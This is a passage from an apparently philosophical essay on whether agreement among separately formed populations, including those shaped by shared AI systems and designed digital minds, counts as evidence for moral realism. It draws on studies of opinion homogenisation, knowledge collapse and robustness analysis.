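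They also simulated the process with a hundred copies of a small OpenAI model, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum. In every round, the simulated people consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, they converged on a view near one end of the range. However, they received no new evidence, and the researchers had told them how far to trust the authority. The result shows how lock-in might happen, but real people could behave differently.

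To study real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the chat website switched to a newer version of a model, because most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. In a separate analysis of the most active users, variety declined on all six measures, but only two declines were statistically significant.

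Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence and don't know what caused the drops. The measure also records only which subjects people raise, so two people who ask about abortion contribute the same concept even if they hold opposite views.

### Knowledge collapse

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) describes how people lose touch with unusual ideas without necessarily believing anything false. The Decoder quotes his example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". The answer is not made up, but a user who stops there will not hear about the other explanations.

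In Peterson's simulation, people can learn by traditional methods, which cover the full range of knowledge, or by a cheaper AI-assisted method, which favours the middle of the range. In *How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge*, he explains that the public's picture of the truth comes from the hundred most recent contributions, so a rare idea disappears once people stop contributing it. A 20 percent discount on the AI method leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than they would be without the discount. This figure follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of a real society. People in the model can prevent this loss of knowledge by seeking out unusual ideas if they think doing so is worth the cost.

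*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents an economic version. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, but they have less reason to make the effort when an AI can tell them what to do. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that a model of this kind predicts collapse only if people cut their effort sharply enough, which the first paper did not measure. The model also assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself, which is becoming harder to defend.

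A related simulation suggests that people could escape this effect by rejecting an AI's answer and relearning for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes the simulation, in which Collins and colleagues studied Rogers' paradox. Copying others may take less effort than learning for oneself and still leave a population no better off, because copiers depend on somebody else to keep learning. Adding an AI that follows the population's average did not remove the paradox, but letting people reject its answer and relearn did.

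The most serious loss for an outsider who treats agreement as evidence would be dissent, because when approval is common, one population's refusal can outweigh several endorsements. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that a few widely used models could determine which views the public notices. People rarely raise an objection they have never come across, whether or not it is correct, so the outsider could then learn little from the absence of objections.

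### What could keep people's views apart

Personalised assistants might preserve differences, because they would reflect each user's opinions rather than the average of everyone's. Qiu and colleagues reply that this replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, since in their model a single person and her assistant can lock in a belief together. This would help the outsider by making different people's errors less correlated, but it would also make each person's views less responsive to evidence.

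Competition between systems could also help. The two assistants in the social media experiment pushed people in opposite directions, so their users ended up further apart than if they had all written alone. But assistants from rival companies would have this effect only where they take different positions, and their models share many preferences.

People also resist AI suggestions. Agarwal's participants accepted only 12 percent of the suggestions they saw, and about a quarter of the people with assistants in the social media experiment accepted none. Those who disagreed with their assistant used it less. Variety rose among some WildChat users, perhaps because they discovered new things to do with a chatbot. An assistant can also introduce people to arguments that nobody around them makes. For example, a child on the island who asks for the best case against common property may get a better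 answer from a chatbot than from any of her teachers.

### Agreement that comes from good arguments

Suppose an AI system shows all three settlements the same argument against punishing children for their parents' crimes, and all three give up the practice. Their agreement could still be evidence that the practice is wrong, even though they did not reach it independently. Mathematicians who accept a theorem have often read the same proof, and we trust their agreement because they would probably have noticed a serious mistake.

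How strongly agreement supports an argument depends on whether a flawed argument would have persuaded people too. Suppose each population always accepts a sound argument and has a 0.5 probability of accepting a flawed one. If ten populations all accept an argument and their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being sound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But populations that judge separately may still miss the same flaw. If half of all flawed arguments persuade every population and the other half persuade none, the ratio is only 2, however many populations accept the argument. An outsider might then learn more by examining the argument directly.

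Writing assistants seem to influence people in ways that have little to do with good arguments. In the social media experiment, opinions moved about equally far in whichever direction the researchers chose. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, biased suggestions in the later experiments changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. The reasons offered therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

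The conversations about conspiracy theories are more encouraging because they did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, and a fact-checker who examined 128 of the AI's claims found no false ones. If many people abandoned a false theory after such conversations, their agreement would partly reflect the facts. Moral arguments are harder to check this way because researchers have no agreed list of true and false moral claims.

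### Why the date of a record matters

An outsider who finds that several populations agree should ask whether they already agreed before they began using the same AI systems. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system would lead all three settlements to endorse their way of life even if it were not good. As in the earlier example of a common cause, their three endorsements have a joint likelihood ratio of 33 if they date from before the system arrived, but about 1.01 if they were recorded only afterwards.

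A record of people's views made before an AI system arrived remains as reliable as it was. If no such record exists, it is hard to create one later, because people cannot reliably report what they used to think. At the end of their experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had believed before it began, and found that the AI assistants had shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Researchers can't solve the problem by discarding AI-generated text either, since people may have taken their ideas from a model and written the words themselves.

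The surveys from 76 countries that Jackson and Medvedev used to compare national values ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Popular chatbots therefore cannot explain any agreement in them, but older common causes, such as colonial rule and television, still could.

Agreement recorded after AI systems became widely used can sometimes be stronger evidence than earlier agreement. If most AI systems argued against a value and people continued to endorse it, their endorsement would count for more than it had before. People may also come to agree because they have learned something new. A useful record of people's views would therefore include their reasons, the AI systems they use and the date. Researchers could then check whether views change first among heavy users, and whether they move towards the views those systems express. Such comparisons will become harder as the number of people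 who have never used AI systems falls.

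## What agreement among future designed populations would show

Records of what people thought before they used the same AI systems will become scarcer, but anyone who founded new populations, whether human settlements or societies of digital minds, could keep such records from the start. The designers could also vary the schooling between populations, write down their aims, and allow contact only after each population had formed its views. An outsider would then have better evidence than history usually provides, though the populations might agree on little.

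### Why present agreement may not last

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several reasons not to infer future moral agreement from what people agree on now. One is that much of today's agreement concerns things useful for almost any purpose, such as health, wealth and autonomy. For example, some philosophers think a life goes well if it is pleasant, and others think it goes well if the person gets what she wants, but both groups favour curing diseases. With far more powerful technology, the first group might aim for constant bliss in which people have hardly any desires left, and the second might think such a life poor.

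Some of today's agreement may also depend on pressure to conform, which could have helped spread liberal values too. The Mormon Church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so small differences in how they reflect may not yet have led them to very different values. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Future people may also alter their own minds and consult AI advisers with different training, which gives them more ways to diverge.

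In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk. The expected distance between two views then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection takes them ten times as far apart. But the model assumes that reflection doesn't tend towards any particular view, and realists and their critics disagree about whether it does. If each step were slightly more likely to go towards one view than away from it, the expected distance would eventually level off.

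These reasons to expect less agreement in future also make any agreement that does occur more informative. If populations normally drift apart as they reflect, few will end up with the same value by chance. Agreement after a thousand years of separate reflection would have a much lower background rate than today's agreement that health is good.

### Free parameters in ethics

People who accept the same moral theory still have many details to settle, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call free parameters. Two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. People who reject utilitarianism have further questions to answer, such as whether anything matters besides welfare and how to weigh one good against another.

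Two populations can be likely to agree on each question but unlikely to agree on all of them. If a theory leaves ten questions open and the populations have an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing on each, the chance that they agree on all ten is only about 11 percent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people value sad films and exhausting exercise, in answer to the argument that people should converge on whichever experiences attract them most because everybody likes attractive experiences and dislikes unpleasant ones. They also quote the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and reading a tragedy have no distinctive quality in common.

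The method of reflection also leaves some choices open. People differ in how much weight they give to intuition or simplicity, and in how far they are willing to move from their starting values. Two populations could therefore begin with identical values and end up with different ones because they reflected by different rules.

Moorhouse and MacAskill need very precise agreement because they think a society that got one important detail wrong could lose most of the value it might have had. The hypothesis about the three settlements doesn't need such precise agreement, because common property and short working days could make for a good life even if the settlers are wrong about which experiences are best.

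### Convergence from very different starting points

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three possibilities. In the first, beings with different preferences hardly ever converge, even under good conditions. In the second, humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. In the third, a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems converge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the second outcome the least plausible of the three, though many people expect it. They think shared human preferences are too weak to settle all the free parameters. Stronger influences might settle them, for instance if the arguments for one view were much better than the rest, or if having a good experience inclined anyone to believe that it was good. But these influences would probably affect aliens and AI systems too.

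Detailed agreement among populations that began with very different values would therefore support moral realism, because discoverable moral facts would help explain it. The absence of such agreement would be weaker evidence against realism. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the true morality, if there is one, would strike most people as alien. A population might avoid learning it, or learn it without changing how it lives. An outsider should therefore record both what each population believes and how it lives.

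Subjectivism is an antirealist view on which what is good depends on someone's preferences, so there are no independent facts about what is good to explain why populations agree. A subjectivist would look for another cause of the agreement, such as rules that help any society to survive. The agreement could still matter to her if her standard is what she would value after reflection. If people whose values initially differed greatly from hers and from one another's all came to hold the same value through reflection, she might well come to hold it too.

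Some commenters told Moorhouse and MacAskill that after reflection they would want other people, at least those now similar to them, to get what they want. This would bring their values closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this hope to a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends forever, because the commenters and the people now similar to them may all change enormously as they reflect.

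### How a new source can rule out a rival explanation

If separately designed populations agreed, an outsider would have to decide how much to trust that agreement. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) examines a similar question about scientific results obtained in several ways.

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He first thought their unusual size and shape might be responsible, but the pollen of other plants moved too. To test whether the motion came from a force found only in living things, he tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, and these also moved. Later physicists varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. After reviewing this work, Jean Perrin concluded in 1913 that the motion came from inside the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

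Philosophers had argued that such varied experiments are valuable because they are independent. Schupbach objects that two experiments with different pollens use the same liquid and the same light, so if one misleads us, the other probably does too. The second experiment was useful because it could rule out an explanation that the first had left open. A new source of evidence does this if its result is very likely under the favoured hypothesis and very unlikely under the rival.

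How much ruling out a rival explanation supports the favoured hypothesis depends on how plausible the rival was. Suppose the explanations are mutually exclusive, with probabilities of 0.3 for the favoured hypothesis, 0.5 for its main rival and 0.2 for everything else. If a new result rules out the main rival and fits the other two equally well, the probability of the favoured hypothesis rises to 0.6. If the rival had started at only 0.02 and everything else at 0.68, ruling it out would have raised that probability only to 0.31.

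Schupbach also allows for rival explanations that could both be true. For example, the life in the settlements may be good, and the designers may also have had a selfish reason to teach approval of it. If the selfish reason would fully account for the approval, the approval gives little support to the claim that the life is good until that reason is ruled out.

For the same reason, a settlement that came to approve of the values even though its designer had tried to teach the opposite would give an outsider stronger evidence than many more settlements that learned to approve of them at school.

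Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for cases like Brown's but doubts that it covers many cases in which scientific models agree. If several models predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease, the fact that it would do so explains their agreement only if the models are good at detecting whether it would, just as a scale shows a person's weight only if it is working. Similarly, the goodness of a way of life explains why people approve of it only if their shaping was truth-tracking. When an outsider eliminates a rival explanation, that explanation's probability is divided among all the others, including ones nobody has thought of.

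### Five checks for designed populations

Schupbach wrote about experiments and models, so applying his account to the values of designed populations extends it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, come closer to the subject by asking what debunking arguments mean for people who choose an AI system's values. They imagine an engineer who has correct values but also has misleading evidence that evolution made her values deeply mistaken. They think she should not simply give the system those values.

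Designers who pass on ordinary human values may pass on whatever errors evolution put there, and agreement among their populations could not reveal these errors. This is one of several rival explanations that an outsider would want to test:

| Check | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| The value goes against the designers' interests | The designers taught it because it suited them |
| The populations started with different values | They kept the values they started with |
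| People could disagree and survive | Dissenters left, died or stayed silent |
| The populations agreed before they had contact | One copied another, or all learned from the same outside source |
| The agreement is specific | Almost any population would endorse something so general or useful |

The settlers' approval of their lives does badly on the first check, because contented people are easier to govern. Approval of servitude would do worse. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill mentions digital beings whose makers will train them to endorse their situation, whatever it is like. If ten populations of digital servants praised service, an outsider would learn almost nothing. If the servants objected, that would be much stronger evidence, because they would have had to overcome their training.

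The settlers' agreement on part of their way of life might be stronger evidence that this part is good. An outsider may at first think there is a 0.5 probability that a shared interest led all three designers to secure approval for this way of life whether or not it was good. She then finds letters in which each designer hopes to rule for life and grow rich on the settlers' work, and describes lessons in obedience and long hours, both of which the settlers came to reject.

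If the letters lower c, the probability of a common cause that guarantees agreement, from 0.5 to 0.05, the maximum likelihood ratio, 1/c, rises from 2 to 20. For someone who started with a probability of 0.1, the highest probability that agreement could justify rises from 0.18 to 0.69.

She would probably end up well short of 0.69. The earlier figures were a truth-tracking chance of 0.1 and a background rate of 0.05. With those figures, if all three settlements share the same reliability, the actual ratio rises from 1.1 to 2.9, which brings her to 0.24. If each settlement's reliability is separate, the ratio is still only about 1.06. The letters allow agreement to be strong evidence, but its strength also depends on how likely the settlers were to recognise a good life.

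The second check addresses a weakness in appeals to reflection. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, compares people who reflect on distorted moral intuitions to a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data. He can't correct the data by thinking about them carefully. But if several groups of assistants made different mistakes and each group's data led to the same conclusion, no single group's mistakes would explain that shared conclusion.

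Varied starting values could help in this way. The island's founders might have admired obedience, the valley's competition and the desert's religious duty. If their grandchildren all came to favour common property and temporary leaders, the founders' values would not explain the agreement. Their shared human nature still might explain it. Digital minds could differ from one another much more than these populations do, but their agreement might still only reflect what is useful, as with the octopus-like species. McKay argues that cultures tend to keep ideas that win converts or make a society richer, whether or not they are true.

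For the third check, the outsider needs to know what happened to people who disagreed. If the valley pays the fare of anyone who wants to leave and most people stay, their approval is better evidence than if leaving meant crossing the mountains alone in winter. Settlements that reject the way of life must also be able to survive, or the outsider will see only those that accept it, because of the selection filter described earlier. A company that made digital minds could create the same filter by deleting or retraining every version that objected, so an outsider should ask to see every version, including those the company abandoned.

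The settlements pass the fourth check if they agreed before they had any contact with each other or consulted the same AI system. Their agreement could still come from a book that all three designers had read.

The unplanned rule about injuries passes the fifth check easily, but general approval of life in the settlements does not. Free parameters are another good place to look for specific agreement. For example, populations might separately settle on the same number of broken legs whose prevention is worth as much as preventing one death. They would be unlikely to choose the same number by chance, and no number is obviously the most useful for a society to believe in.

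Whether agreement is evidence also depends on people's reasons. Harris argues that Schupbach's account does not apply when models make incompatible assumptions about what they describe and scientists want to know whether the models' shared result is true of it. Populations can also have incompatible reasons for a shared rule. The islanders might support the rule about injuries because God commands it, and the valley people because there is no God to punish offenders. At least one group would then have the wrong reason, and its agreement could be luck. But both groups might have adopted the rule because they saw that it stopped feuds, and thought of the religious reasons afterwards.

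Hassan asks realists for a genuine history of how people came to agree, but historians seldom have all the records these checks require. Future designers could register their aims and the founders' values in advance, as medical researchers register a trial before they know its result.

An outsider shouldn't score a population by counting the checks it passes. On Schupbach's account, if one box of letters shows that the designers had other aims, and so makes the rival explanation improbable, a second box showing the same thing adds little. The outsider would learn more from evidence she has not yet looked for, such as interviews with people who left.

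### What disagreement would mean

Anyone who would become more confident in H if the populations agreed must become less confident if they do not. If A means that they all endorse the way of life, the laws of probability require that

P(H) = P(A) × P(H | A) + P(not-A) × P(H | not-A).

The outsider's present probability is thus a weighted average of the two probabilities she might have afterwards. If one is higher than her present probability, the other must be lower.

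If c is 0.05, reliability is shared and the life has an initial probability of 0.1 of being good, the three settlements have only about a 6 percent chance of all endorsing it. If they do, the probability that it is good rises to 0.24. If at least one does not, the probability falls only to 0.09, because the outsider already thought agreement unlikely.

Disagreement should lower a designer's confidence more if he expected agreement. Suppose he thinks that three populations would agree 90 percent of the time if his favourite way of life were good and 30 percent of the time if it were not. If he starts out 50 percent confident that it is good, disagreement should lower his confidence to 12.5 percent. He can't treat agreement as confirmation and then blame every disagreement on bad schooling. Some schooling may be bad, but he should say beforehand which kinds would disqualify a population.

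The pattern of disagreement matters too. If every population ends up with its own designer's values, the designers evidently determined those values, and each population's endorsement is weak evidence for them. If the populations end up far from their designers and from one another, the designers had less control, but reflection did not lead the populations to the same values either. A realist could say that most of them reasoned badly, while a subjectivist would have expected them to disagree.

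Populations may also differ because several ways of life are good, or because different lives suit different beings. Digital minds that never tire, for example, would have less reason to want short working days. If populations agree about one thing but disagree about most others, the agreement is more informative, because the disagreements show that no influence was making everyone think alike about everything.

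A compromise can look like moral agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on the correct values, and think trade between groups with different values is a more likely route to a very good future. In one of their examples, most people use the Milky Way to build the society they want, and a utilitarian minority gets the other galaxies within reach. Both sides would accept this division because each gets nearly everything it wants, so their acceptance is not evidence that either side's values are correct.

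### The cost of keeping populations apart

Some of the checks would be hard on the people living under them. Isolated settlements could not use one another's medicine or hear one another's music and arguments. To vary the starting values, teachers might have to raise some children with values the teachers thought wrong. If a way of life turned out to be bad, people would have lived it, perhaps for generations, to provide the evidence.

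Enforced isolation also spoils some of the evidence. A designer who guards the island's harbour to prevent copying also stops people from leaving and from hearing the case against their way of life, so the island passes the fourth check but does worse on the third.

Digital minds may not avoid the problem, even though they would be the easiest populations to isolate. A researcher could run thousands of separate populations on computers, but if such minds have interests that matter morally, doing so would multiply any wrong done to them. Dale and Saad mention, but don't explore, the possibility that giving such beings values could violate their rights, and that we may owe them some say in what they value. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups who campaigned for themselves, whereas designers could make digital minds that never complain.

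The benefit of isolation may also be small. In the example above, the outsider would most likely move from 0.1 to 0.09, which would hardly change anyone's decisions. Isolation would be easier to defend if the result could settle an important choice and no other evidence were easier to get. But there often is such evidence, including the designers' letters and the views of communities that already choose to live apart.

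Populations can also write down their values and reasons before they meet. A further test, once they have met, is whether people keep a value after hearing the other populations' best objections to it.
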